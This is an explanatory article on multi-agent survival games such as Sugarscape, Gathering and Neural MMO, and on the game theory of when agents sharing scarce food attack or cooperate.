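# Survival games in which agents can attack one another: when they fight and when they cooperate over scarce resources

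## What is a survival game in which agents can attack one another?

A survival game is a simulated world in which several agents lose energy or health over time, must gather food to stay alive, and can attack one another. An agent is any program that receives information about its surroundings and picks an action in response. Most of these worlds are gridworlds, which are boards of square cells where agents move and act in discrete time steps. Social scientists built an early and influential one in the 1990s. AI researchers have since used neural networks as the agents in similar worlds and, from about 2024, language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researchers study when agents fight over scarce food and when they leave one another alone or even help.

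In a simple example, two agents, A and B, have one food cell between them. Each agent starts with 3 units of energy and uses 1 unit per turn, called upkeep. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. The cell holds 6 units of food. On its turn, an agent can gather the food, move to a neighbouring cell, give some of its energy to the other agent, or attack.

Suppose A gathers while B waits. After upkeep, A has 8 units and B has 2, and B will starve two turns later if nothing changes. If A gives B 3 units, both have 5. Whether this saves B or only delays its death depends on how fast the food returns. A cell that refills with 6 units every three turns exactly covers the upkeep of both agents, so both can survive indefinitely. If the cell refills every six turns, it yields 1 unit a turn, which is enough for only one agent. Both agents then cannot survive indefinitely however they divide the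 food, a condition called fatal scarcity.

If B attacks before A has gathered, and an attack kills the victim and gives its energy to the killer, B ends the turn with 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 units and has the food cell to itself. B could have survived without killing A if the food returns quickly, though the killing removes the risk that A attacks first. If the food returns slowly, B could not have survived for long beside a well-fed A. The calculation changes again if an attack only sends A away for ten turns, or if it uses 3 units of B's energy. Much of the research on these games involves calculations like these, with many more agents and turns.

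### Observation, action and learning

At every time step, the program that runs the world gives each agent an observation, usually limited to the nearby part of the board. In Gathering, a game studied in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam. Each player sees 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side, and then takes one of eight actions: a step in any of four directions, a turn to the left or right, a shot of the beam, or standing still. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observation. A policy can be as short as "eat if there is food here, otherwise walk north", or consist of the tens of thousands of adjustable numbers in a small neural network.

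Reinforcement learning is a way to arrive at a policy without writing it by hand. The designer attaches a number, the reward, to what happens in the game. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and a training procedure adjusts its network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In Gathering an apple brings a reward of 1 and a hit with the beam brings nothing. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, built a larger world of that name on the model of online role-playing games, and rewarded an agent with 1 for every time step it stayed alive. Training in both games aims at the discounted sum of rewards,

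R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.99.

A reward a hundred steps away is therefore worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, as much as an immediate one, and a Neural MMO agent that never died would collect a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The discount matters when agents can fight because loot comes immediately, while the harm from a lasting feud comes later.

A self-interested learner trains only on its own reward, which does not depend on how well the other agents do. As Leibo and colleagues point out, the only possible motive for firing the beam in Gathering is competition over the apples. When an agent dies, its network goes on to play the next life, so death changes the policy only through the reward it cuts off or the penalty the designer has attached to dying.

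A language-model agent needs no training in the game. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight commercial models, in separate experiments, on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step the model receives a text prompt that includes the rules: moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, a food source provides 50, and an agent can "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy. The prompt also lists the agent's energy and age, the relative positions of food and neighbours, any messages, and notes that the model wrote over the last three steps. The model replies with a summary, its "thoughts", a move and new notes, and may add a gift, an attack or a message. The prompt contains no instruction to survive and the game gives no reward, so the agent's behaviour depends on the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt.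 Masumori and Ikegami report, however, that the wordings "attack" and "attack and eliminate" led to comparable behaviour in preliminary runs.

### Why the game is mixed-motive

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Reinforcement learning had its most famous successes in two-sided games of this kind. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) contrasts them with situations in which agents must also learn when to cooperate. Fully cooperative games, in which all agents receive the same reward, are at the opposite extreme from zero-sum games.

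A survival game is usually mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly conflict and partly agree. Food that one agent eats is food that another cannot, but both can live if the food returns fast enough, and both can starve if they spend their turns fighting. The game need not be zero-sum even when there is too little food for every agent to survive. In Oasis, a survival game that Baker designed, three agents share enough food for only two. Two of them can do well by joining forces against the third, and all three can do badly if they all fight one another.

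### From Sugarscape to language models

Many of these worlds descend from Sugarscape, which the social scientist Joshua Epstein and the computer modeller Robert Axtell built at the Brookings Institution and described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Its agents are scattered over a grid with two peaks of a renewable food called sugar. Each agent moves to the free cell with the most sugar that it can see along the grid, and eats. Its metabolism sets how much sugar it uses to stay alive, and it dies when its sugar runs out. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, credit the book with the first systematic use in social science of agent-based modelling, in which researchers give individuals simple local rules and watch what the population does. They also class Sugarscape among the deliberately simple models, which resemble real societies only in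 a few qualitative respects.

Combat is an optional rule in Sugarscape. It divides the agents into a red and a blue tribe, according to whether ones or zeros are in the majority in a string of cultural tags that each agent carries. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, quotes the rule in full and translates it into a formal language. An agent whose turn it is goes through these steps:

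1. Look along the four directions of the grid, up to the limit of vision.
2. Discard each cell that holds a member of the agent's own tribe or a richer member of the other tribe.
3. Value each remaining cell at V = s + min(α, w), where s is the sugar on the cell, w is the wealth of any occupant, and α is a fixed cap on loot.
4. Discard each cell where the agent would be open to retaliation.
5. Go to the nearest cell with the highest value and collect that value. If the cell had an occupant, the occupant dies and leaves the game for good.

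In Kehoe's reading of the fourth step, a cell is safe if every member of the other tribe within range of it would be poorer than the attacker would be after the attack. If the cap is 10 and a red agent with 20 units of sugar attacks a blue agent with 15 on a cell that holds 2, the red agent gains 2 + 10 = 12 units and ends with 32. A second blue agent within range would rule out the attack if it had 35 units, but not if it had 30. Lowering the cap makes killing both less profitable and less safe. With a cap of 5, the attacker would end with only 27 units, so the neighbour with 30 would protect the victim.

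The rule does not specify whether an agent looks for avengers from its current cell or from the cell where it would land; Kehoe assumes the landing cell. It also does not specify what an agent does when every cell within reach is open to retaliation. Kehoe's agents then stay where they are, though the specification mentions that an agent with no escape might as well attack and risk retaliation. Programmers who fill these gaps differently may get different amounts of killing from the same rule.

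The combat rule makes an agent kill a poorer stranger whenever that is the best safe move in view. Researchers can therefore use the model to study what follows from violence, but not whether agents would choose it if they had another option. In *The Gods of Sugarscape*, a *Science News* report on the project, Peterson (1996) wrote that some versions of the rule soon separated the tribes, with one on each sugar peak, and that in other cases one tribe exterminated the other. When Epstein and Axtell combined combat with reproduction and cultural change, growing tribes met in the lowlands between the peaks, and violent expansion alternated with peaceful periods.

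Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, allowed researchers to test whether agents learn to attack instead of assuming that they do. In Gathering, firing the beam is one of eight actions, and players learn how often to use it over 40 million steps of training. Neural MMO applied this approach to worlds with up to 128 agents at a time, and Oasis applied it to a world with simulated physics instead of a grid. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) introduced Eldorado, a smaller version of Neural MMO with two agents who can both see the whole map. Masumori and Ikegami later returned to Sugarscape with language-model agents. They kept its grid, food and upkeep, but replaced the fixed combat rule with what the model writes in the line marked "Attack".

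### How the rules of attack differ

An attacker in these games can gain loot, relief from a competitor, or both, and the balance varies by game. In Gathering, hitting a player twice with the beam removes it for a set number of time steps. The shooter gains only undisturbed access to the apples, so it benefits more the longer the player is gone. In Eldorado, the gain is mostly loot. A blow takes 1 of the victim's 10 health points and steals one unit of food and one of water. That is exactly what an agent consumes each turn, so an agent that lands a blow every turn can live entirely on what it steals. Killing the victim does little to reduce competition, because a dead agent reappears at once.

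In Neural MMO, attackers can make both gains. Each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water to the attacker, and an agent starts with 10 health points. A melee blow does 10 points of damage to a target within one cell. A ranged attack does 2 points at up to two cells, and a "mage" attack does 1 point at up to three cells and freezes the target for two steps. A single melee blow can kill an agent at full health and give the attacker 10 units of food, as much as two forest tiles provide. Suarez and colleagues deliberately made melee too strong to check that agents would learn to keep their distance.

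Attackers often give up little by attacking. A shot in Gathering uses up a time step in which the player could have walked towards an apple. A Neural MMO agent can move and attack in the same step, so its main risk is that the other agent attacks back. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, agents use energy to move, stay in place, send a message and reproduce, but the rules list no energy use for attacking. Unlike the winner of a real fight, who may come away wounded, an attacker in these games is injured only if the victim manages to strike back.

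How much an agent needs to rob others depends on the food supply. An empty forest tile in Neural MMO has a 2.5 percent chance of regrowing at each step, so it takes 40 steps on average and then yields 5 units. One tile therefore gives at most about an eighth of a unit per step, and an agent that burns one unit per step and does not rob needs at least eight tiles. A food tile in Eldorado gives 6 units and recharges in 6 turns, which is enough for one agent. Masumori and Ikegami ran some trials with two agents and no food, so each agent could gain energy only from the other.

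Agents that can't give gifts or send messages can cooperate only through restraint, by not attacking or by leaving some food for others. An agent that can give away energy can keep a starving neighbour alive, though this leaves less for itself, and one that can send messages can also make requests, promises or threats. Other optional rules in Sugarscape allow trade and loans, but the combat rule doesn't let agents show mercy or negotiate.

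| Game | What an attack does | Cost or risk to the attacker | Return of the dead or removed | Food | Gifts or messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell | Kills; steals wealth up to a cap | None in the act; the rule avoids likely revenge | Never | Grows back at a set rate | Neither under the combat rule |
| Gathering, Leibo and colleagues | Two hits remove the rival; steals nothing | One time step per shot | After a set time | Each apple returns after a set time | Neither |
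| Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues | Injures; steals food and water for each point of damage | A blow in return | Never; new agents join up to a limit | 2.5% chance of regrowth per step | Neither |
| Oasis, Baker | Injures | A blow in return | After 100 time steps | Enough for two of three agents | Neither |
| Eldorado, Ivanov and colleagues | Injures; steals one unit each of food and water | A blow in return | At once | Returns after 6 turns | Neither |
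| Sugarscape-style grid, Masumori and Ikegami | Kills; takes the victim's energy | No energy charge | Never; survivors may reproduce | Regenerates; absent in some trials | Both |

These differences also limit what we can conclude from an attack rate, which is the share of actions, time steps or trials that contain an attack. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, one attack kills, according to the rules in the prompt. In Eldorado, an agent in full health can usually survive nine blows, and in Gathering, a player who has been hit comes back unharmed.

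## When does the power to attack create a social dilemma?

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but greed or fear gives each agent a reason to defect. In a survival game, cooperating usually means leaving the other agents alone, and defecting means attacking them. The power to attack does not always create a social dilemma, because sometimes an agent has nothing to gain from attacking, or everyone would die even if nobody attacked.

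### Greed and fear

In the simplest case, two agents each choose once between peace and attack. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs as follows. R, the reward, is what each agent gets if both are peaceful. P, the punishment, is what each gets if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets T, the temptation, and its victim gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

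1. R > P: mutual peace is better than mutual attack.
2. R > S: mutual peace is better than being a peaceful victim.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual peace is better than an even chance of being the lone attacker or the victim.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Suppose a patch yields 12 units of food. Two peaceful agents get 6 each. If only one attacks, it drives the other away and gets 10, its victim gets 1, and the fight wastes the last unit. If both attack, they lose so much time and energy that each ends up with 3. The first three conditions hold, since 6 is more than 3, 6 is more than 1, and the peaceful pair's total of 12 is more than the 11 that an attacker and its victim get between them. An agent facing a peaceful neighbour gains 4 units by attacking, which is the greed motive. An agent facing an attacker gains 2 units by fighting back, which is the fear motive. A game with both motives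 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 3 instead of 6.

If food is so plentiful that a peaceful agent can already gather all it can use, attacking such an agent only wastes time and leaves the attacker with 4 units. The greed motive is gone, but an agent that expects an attack still does better to fight, so the game is a Stag Hunt. If food is as scarce as before but fights are so destructive that mutual attack leaves both agents with 0, a victim does better to accept its single unit than to fight back. The greed motive then remains without the fear motive, and the game is Chicken.

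| Situation | R | T | S | P | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 6 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Plentiful food | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | Stag Hunt |
| Ruinous fights | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | Chicken |

In the last two games, an agent's best choice depends on the probability q that it expects the other agent to attack. Peace earns an average of 6(1 − q) + q = 6 − 5q in all three games. In the Stag Hunt, attacking earns 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q, which is more than peace only if q is above one half. Agents that trust each other can therefore stay at peace indefinitely, while agents that don't will fight even though both would prefer peace. In Chicken, attacking earns 10(1 − q), which is more than peace only if q is below 0.8, so an agent should attack unless it thinks the other is very likely to attack.

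The third condition fails when an attack wastes nothing. If a lone attacker netted 11 of the 12 units and its victim got 1, the two agents could take turns attacking and average 6 each, the same as if neither attacked.

Agents in real survival games are seldom evenly matched. One may be stronger or better fed, so each has its own four payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states the conditions separately for each agent, and requires that greed hold for both or that fear hold for both. If a strong agent gains by robbing a weak one and has nothing to fear from it, while the weak agent has reason to defend itself but could never profit from an attack, then greed holds only for the strong agent and fear only for the weak one. The game is then simple predation rather than a social dilemma.

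For larger groups, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of other cooperators changes. Greed means that a defector earns more than a cooperator when all the others cooperate, and fear means that a defector earns more when none of the others do. Both motives can therefore arise in the same world at different times, with greed strongest when the population is peaceful and fear strongest when it is violent.

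### From single choices to whole policies

Agents in a gridworld act over many steps rather than choosing once between peace and attack. In Gathering, the apple game with the beam, each player takes 1,000 actions per episode. One shot may be an accident or self-defence, and an agent that is about to attack may spend many steps walking towards its rival. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies rather than to single actions, and they call a social dilemma defined this way a sequential social dilemma.

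The definition starts from a Markov game, which is the standard mathematical description of a world with several agents. A two-player Markov game consists of

- a set of states, where a state is everything true of the world at one moment, such as the positions of players and apples;
- an observation function, which gives the part of the state that each player can see;
- a set of actions for each player;
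- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a reward function for each player.

Player i's long-term payoff, Vᵢ(π₁, π₂; s), is the expected discounted sum of its rewards when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows policy π₂ from a starting state s.

Take a cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D. The four payoffs to player 1 are then

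R(s) = V₁(C, C; s), P(s) = V₁(D, D; s), S(s) = V₁(C, D; s), T(s) = V₁(D, C; s),

and player 2's payoffs mirror them. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies, such that from at least one state the four payoffs meet the four conditions above.

Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues propose measuring a behaviour, such as how often a policy fires the beam, and setting two cut-offs. Policies below the lower one are cooperative, policies above the higher one are defecting, and those in between are neither. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) instead puts policies on a scale of cooperativeness and computes the payoffs for any two of them, treating the more cooperative one as C. This suits survival games, where an agent might attack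 only when it is starving, but it means one world can contain many different dilemmas.

Nobody can calculate these payoffs by hand for a world with thousands of states, so researchers estimate them by playing trained policies against each other. The table of average scores is an empirical payoff matrix. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues proceeded in these steps:

1. They trained players in many versions of the game, which differed in how fast apples returned and how long a player stayed out after two hits.
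2. They took policies from the versions with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperative set, since these players rarely fired. Policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals made up the defecting set.
3. They drew one policy from each set for each player and matched these policies against each other for one episode.
4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
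5. They repeated the draws and matches until the averages in the table settled.
6. They checked the averages against the four conditions, and did the same for each combination of apple supply and removal time.

Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed motive exists because a player that removes its rival has all the apples. The fear motive exists because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so P is greater than S. Other versions were not dilemmas, either because mutual peace earned players no more reward than mutual attack or because neither motive was present. Applying the same method to Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves hunt a prey and a defector hunts alone, revealed all three kinds of dilemma.

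An empirical payoff matrix depends on the policies used to build it as much as on the environment. A player trained where apples are scarce may keep shooting when tested where they are plentiful, although a player trained with plentiful apples would have learned not to. The matrix also does not show how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, an attacker must learn to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful player can nearly ignore the other player. A matrix with only two kinds of policy also leaves out agents that are peaceful until someone attacks them.

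### Hawks and Doves

Biologists had studied a similar problem long before. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so rarely use them on their own species. Male snakes, for example, wrestle without biting. This restraint was usually explained as good for the species. They used game theory to argue that it can also be good for the individual.

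The best-known model from this work has two strategies. Hawks fight for a resource, while Doves share it with other Doves and give it up to Hawks. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) uses the standard payoffs, from a 1976 paper by Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker. The resource is worth V and an escalated fight costs C. Two Doves get V/2 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V, and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average.

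If a fraction p of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Hawks and Doves do equally well when V − pC = 0, so p = V/C. If the share of Hawks is below this, Hawks do better than Doves and their share should grow, and if it is above, their share should shrink. When V is greater than C, Hawks always do better. If two agents contest 12 units of food and the loser of a fight loses 20 units, the model predicts that either 60 percent of agents are Hawks or every agent plays Hawk 60 percent of the time. Either way, the average payoff is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 units, compared with 6 if everyone were a Dove.

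In the earlier notation, R = V/2, T = V, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. Greed is always present, but fear is present only if V is greater than C. Hawk-Dove is therefore close to Chicken when the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the food (C > V), and close to a Prisoner's Dilemma when it does not (C < V). It does not quite meet the third condition, because 2R and T + S both equal V. A Hawk that takes food from a Dove destroys none of it, so two agents that took turns playing Hawk and Dove would do as well as two that shared.

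A more valuable resource can make everyone worse off. *Rapid environmental change in games* points out that when animals adjust fully to such a resource, their average payoff may fall because they fight more. The average payoff at equilibrium, (1 − V/C)V/2, is highest when V, the value of the resource, is half of C, the cost of a fight. If a fight costs 20, food worth 10 brings each agent 2.5 on average, while food worth 16 brings only 1.6. Costlier fights raise the average payoff. If a fight over 12 units of food costs 40 instead of 20, the average payoff rises from 2.4 to 4.2.

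The balance between Hawks and Doves can also break down in small populations. In simulations for *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, the share of Hawks evolved to the predicted value when that value was at most 90 percent. When the predicted share was higher, the few remaining Doves died out by chance. The Hawks then met only each other, lost more on average than they gained, and went extinct.

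Hawk-Dove has two further equilibria, in which one player always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) found a similar pattern in learning agents. Two agents started at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each was trained to reach the opposite side. An agent got a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step, and a large penalty for colliding with the other, which also ended the episode. Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight and the other learned to step aside or wait, with the aggressive role going to whichever agent happened to find the reward first.

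Reddi and Vinnicombe's world had no food and no way to attack, and the "death" in their payoff table is a collision. They worked out the payoffs from the rules instead of measuring them, and they don't report how many training runs they did. As they describe it, an agent that gives way gets the same reward whatever the other does, so R equals S and the second condition for a social dilemma fails. The agents had a coordination problem, in which they do best jointly when exactly one gives way. People can settle who gives way by a convention such as ownership. The experiment is still relevant to survival games because it suggests that identical learners can end up in unequal roles through an accident of training.

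An agent that meets many others needs a more flexible policy. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes among its test worlds a gridworld version of Hawk-Dove, where players collect hawk or dove items before they interact. A newcomer among seven Doves does best by playing Hawk. Agents that live among Hawks must watch what others collect, then avoid the Hawks or play Dove against them.

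### When a dead rival cannot retaliate

Maynard Smith and Price's original simulation had five strategies, including Retaliator, which the simple Hawk-Dove model leaves out. A Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent makes a dangerous attack, and then it attacks dangerously too. Another strategy, Mouse, never attacks dangerously and flees from any opponent that does. A win added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous attack had a 10 percent chance of causing a serious injury. Over 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing, Hawks gained an average of 80 points against Mice but lost an average of 18.1 against Retaliators. Two Retaliators averaged 29 points each. In a population of Retaliators, none of the other strategies did better, so Hawks could not spread.

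A Retaliator can strike back only if it survives the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price note that if each dangerous attack had a 90 percent chance of causing serious injury, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would become the stable strategy. Some survival games, such as Neural MMO and Masumori and Ikegami's, are at this extreme because the first blow can kill.

Suppose the two agents in the food patch example play its Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and value each round at a fraction δ of the round before. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, keeping the peace until the other attacks and then attacking in every later round. Peace brings each agent 6 units a round, or 6/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that attacks first gets 10 units once and 3 in each later round, or 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ) in total. Peace is at least as good if δ is 4/7 or more. Patient agents can therefore keep the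 peace, because what they would lose in later rounds outweighs the one-time gain from attacking.

Now suppose that an attack kills, and that the killer has all 12 units to itself from the next round on. Its total is 10 + 12δ/(1 − δ), which is more than peace brings at every value of δ. Even if the attacker netted only 2 units in the round of the killing, it would still do better than under peace whenever δ was above 0.4. Greater patience, which helped keep the peace when the victim could strike back, now makes killing more worthwhile. The result depends on the attack succeeding, on no third agent avenging the victim, and on the killer having a use for the extra food. An agent that can eat only 6 units a round gains nothing from having the patch to itself.

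Economists have found the same reversal among firms. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, model two companies that sell the same product. A company that makes a loss in any period closes for good. In ordinary models, the two can keep prices high by each threatening to return to normal competition if the other cheats. Beviá and colleagues prove that this threat can fail when one company can ruin the other without ruining itself and cares enough about the future. That company would not stay in normal competition, because it would rather flood the market, bankrupt its rival and become a monopolist.

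They also prove that patient companies can still cooperate at levels of output where neither could bankrupt the other without going bankrupt too. The counterpart in a survival game would be two agents, neither of which can kill the other without dying too. A designer could create this situation by making attacks slow or letting a dying agent strike a last blow. Agents that return after a delay, as in Gathering and Oasis, can also retaliate, at least if they can recognise who removed them.

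A living rival, so far only a competitor, may also be useful. Wakeley and Nowak (2019), in *A two-player iterated survival game*, analyse a game in which two players must survive a fixed number of dangerous steps, and a player whose partner dies has to go on alone. The payoff is the probability of surviving to the end. In one of their examples, a single step is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator survives the step with probability 0.97 beside another cooperator and 0.94 beside a defector, while a defector survives with probability 0.99 beside a cooperator and 0.95 beside another defector.

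To see what happens over a longer game, suppose also that a lone player survives each step with probability 0.90 and that the two players' survival chances within a step are independent. After 10 steps, defecting is still the better choice. A player with a cooperative partner has a 76 percent chance of being alive if it defects and 68 percent if it cooperates. After 50 steps the order is reversed:

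| Chance of surviving 50 steps | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Player defects | 7.1% | 2.0% |

In a long enough game, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, because a defector depends on its partner and defecting makes that partner less likely to survive. Wakeley and Nowak prove this for games in which two cooperators are more likely to survive a step together than any other pair or a lone player. The players in their model never retaliate or change their behaviour, so the result does not depend on reciprocity. *The Consequences of Switching Strategies* (2020), which extends the model, also notes that a long game can stop being a dilemma when lone players have poor prospects. According to *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025), cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also benefits when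 organisms must consume more to stay alive.

These models describe a different kind of hardship from the scarcity that makes Gathering players more aggressive, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A partner helps Wakeley and Nowak's players survive something like cold nights or a predator, but makes the shortage worse for agents on a food patch. Most survival games with attacks involve the second kind of hardship, unless the designer adds a common enemy or a task that needs two agents.

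An agent may also be able to leave. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma end their association and live alone. Cooperation had better prospects when the payoff for living alone was neither too high nor too low. On a grid, the value of leaving depends on how far away the next food is, so a map with one rich patch may produce a different amount of violence than a map with several smaller patches, even if the total food supply is the same.

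### When there is too little food for everyone

The payoffs in the food example are units of food, but an agent in a survival game may care only about whether it lives. Suppose that neither agent has any reserves, and that each dies if it gets less food in a round than its upkeep. The same patch, with the same 12 units, then has these results:

| Upkeep per round | Both peaceful (6 each) | One attacks (10 and 1) | Both attack (3 each) |
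|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both live | Attacker lives, victim dies | Both live |
| 5 | Both live | Attacker lives, victim dies | Both die |
| 8 | Both die | Attacker lives, victim dies | Both die |
| 11 | Both die | Both die | Both die |

None of the rows is a social dilemma. With an upkeep of 3, mutual attack is as safe as mutual peace. With an upkeep of 5, peace saves both agents, and neither could improve its chances by attacking. No game can be a social dilemma if every payoff is either 1 for survival or 0 for death, because R > P then requires R = 1 and P = 0. Greed would require T > 1 and fear would require S < 0, and neither is possible. A dilemma arises only if survival is uncertain, as in Wakeley and Nowak's game, or if agents also value something else, such as a store of food.

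The table suggests why moderate hardship might favour cooperation over generations. With an upkeep of 5, peaceful pairs live and violent pairs die, while both kinds live at 3 and die at 8. *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation* (2014) reports a pattern like this in simulated populations, where players who reached a payoff threshold could reproduce and the rest died. Cooperation did best at intermediate thresholds, whether the underlying game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a version of Chicken.

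An upkeep of 8 is a case of fatal scarcity, since two agents need 16 units and the patch yields 12. The first three conditions all fail. If the agents share the food peacefully, both die, and one can live only by taking at least 8 units. If mutual attack were a fight to the death that left the winner with enough food, each agent would have a 50 percent chance of living, so both would be better off fighting than sharing. They would do as well or better by drawing lots, but the loser would have no reason to accept its death once it had lost.

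Maynard Smith and Price reach the same conclusion for animals. In their simulation, a contestant that retreated unhurt lost nothing, because it could expect other chances to mate. If it instead lost 100 points, as many as for a serious injury, Hawk would be the best strategy. They connect this case with species in which an individual's reproductive success depends entirely on a single fight.

*The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* makes the payoffs in Hawk-Dove depend on a player's wealth. When Hawks and Doves are equally common, Dove is the better strategy for players below a certain level of wealth, even if the prize is worth more than the loss from fighting. An agent with little energy may therefore have more reason than a rich one to avoid a fight, provided it can survive without the food at stake.

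Whether fatal scarcity removes the dilemma also depends on how we measure success. Suppose the 12 units are all the food there will ever be, and each agent burns 1 unit a turn. No agent can survive indefinitely, but two peaceful agents live 6 turns each, while a lone attacker lives 10 turns and its victim 1. If we measure success by the number of turns an agent lives, the game is the original Prisoner's Dilemma again. Neural MMO rewards its agents by this measure.

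Masumori and Ikegami's trials with two agents and no food are a borderline case. Suppose each agent has E units of energy and stays put, which uses 1 unit per step. If neither attacks, each lives E steps. If one kills the other and takes its energy, the killer lives about 2E steps and the victim loses the E steps it had left. Killing transfers survival time from one agent to the other without reducing the total, so peace may be fairer, but it does not make the two agents better off as a group.

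## Does scarcity teach learning agents to fight?

The payoff conditions show when an agent would gain by attacking, but a learner that starts out acting at random may never discover this. Three early experiments tested what learners actually do. In Gathering (2017), players shot at each other more when apples were scarce. In Survivor (2018), agents killed more when many of them crowded around a fixed supply of food, although the designers also rewarded them for attacking in groups. In Neural MMO (2019), larger populations spread out over the map in search of food that nobody else was eating.

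### Fewer apples, more shooting

Each player in Gathering learns with its own deep Q-network. This is a neural network that takes in what the player sees and estimates, for each of the eight actions, the discounted sum of rewards that will follow. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When action a in view o brings reward r and leads to a new view o′, training moves the estimate for that action a little towards

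r + γ max Q(o′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new view.

A hit brings no reward, so a player learns to value firing the beam only through what follows. A player alone with the apples collects more of them, so it learns to expect more reward when it sees no rival. It then learns to expect more reward from the shots that led to such views, and later from turning and taking aim.

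Each player's network treats the other player as a slowly changing part of the environment and does not model how it learns. The players act at random at first, and the share of random actions falls to 10 percent during training. Firing the beam is one of eight possible actions, so even a player with no use for it would fire about once in 80 actions.

Leibo and colleagues trained players with different apple supplies and removal times, then measured the attack rate, defined as the number of shots divided by the number of steps in which both players were in play. Players became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or removals lasted long, and less so when apples returned quickly or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the attack rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

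Scarcity can therefore lead to conflict even when the designer does not reward it, but it is less clear why. When apples appear more slowly, a player gains more by removing a rival, but it also loses less by stopping to shoot. A player waiting 20 steps for the next apple gives up almost nothing when it fires, while one surrounded by apples misses a chance to collect one. The attack rate includes missed shots, so some of the increase could come from players firing because they have nothing better to do. Players in Gathering also don't need apples to survive, so scarcity lowers their scores but cannot starve them.

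### Patience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners' discount factor γ, which sets how much weight they give to later rewards. Players with a higher γ shot more, probably because an attacker spends time attacking before it can collect the extra apples.

Suppose apples appear at a rate of 0.2 per step and two peaceful players collect 0.1 each. An attacker spends 20 steps chasing its rival and collecting nothing, then has all the apples to itself for 30 steps. Compared with staying peaceful, it loses 2 apples during the chase and gains 3 afterward, for a net gain of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the default in Gathering, the net gain is still about 0.3 apples. At γ = 0.95, the attack loses about 0.7 apples because the later gains are discounted more heavily. When apples return faster than one player can pick them, even patient players don't learn to shoot, since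 they gain nothing from being alone.

Patience often has the opposite effect in repeated dilemmas, as in the grim-trigger example above. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners settle into cooperation. In one of its games, an agent can give up c of its own payoff to raise its partner's by b, and each agent observes what both did in the previous round. Two learners can sustain grim trigger if γ > c/b, although this becomes unstable when γ is large and random actions are rare. If γ > c/(b − c), they can more reliably sustain win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both agents made the same choice and defects after rounds in which they differed. For c = 1 and b = 3, the thresholds are one third and one half.

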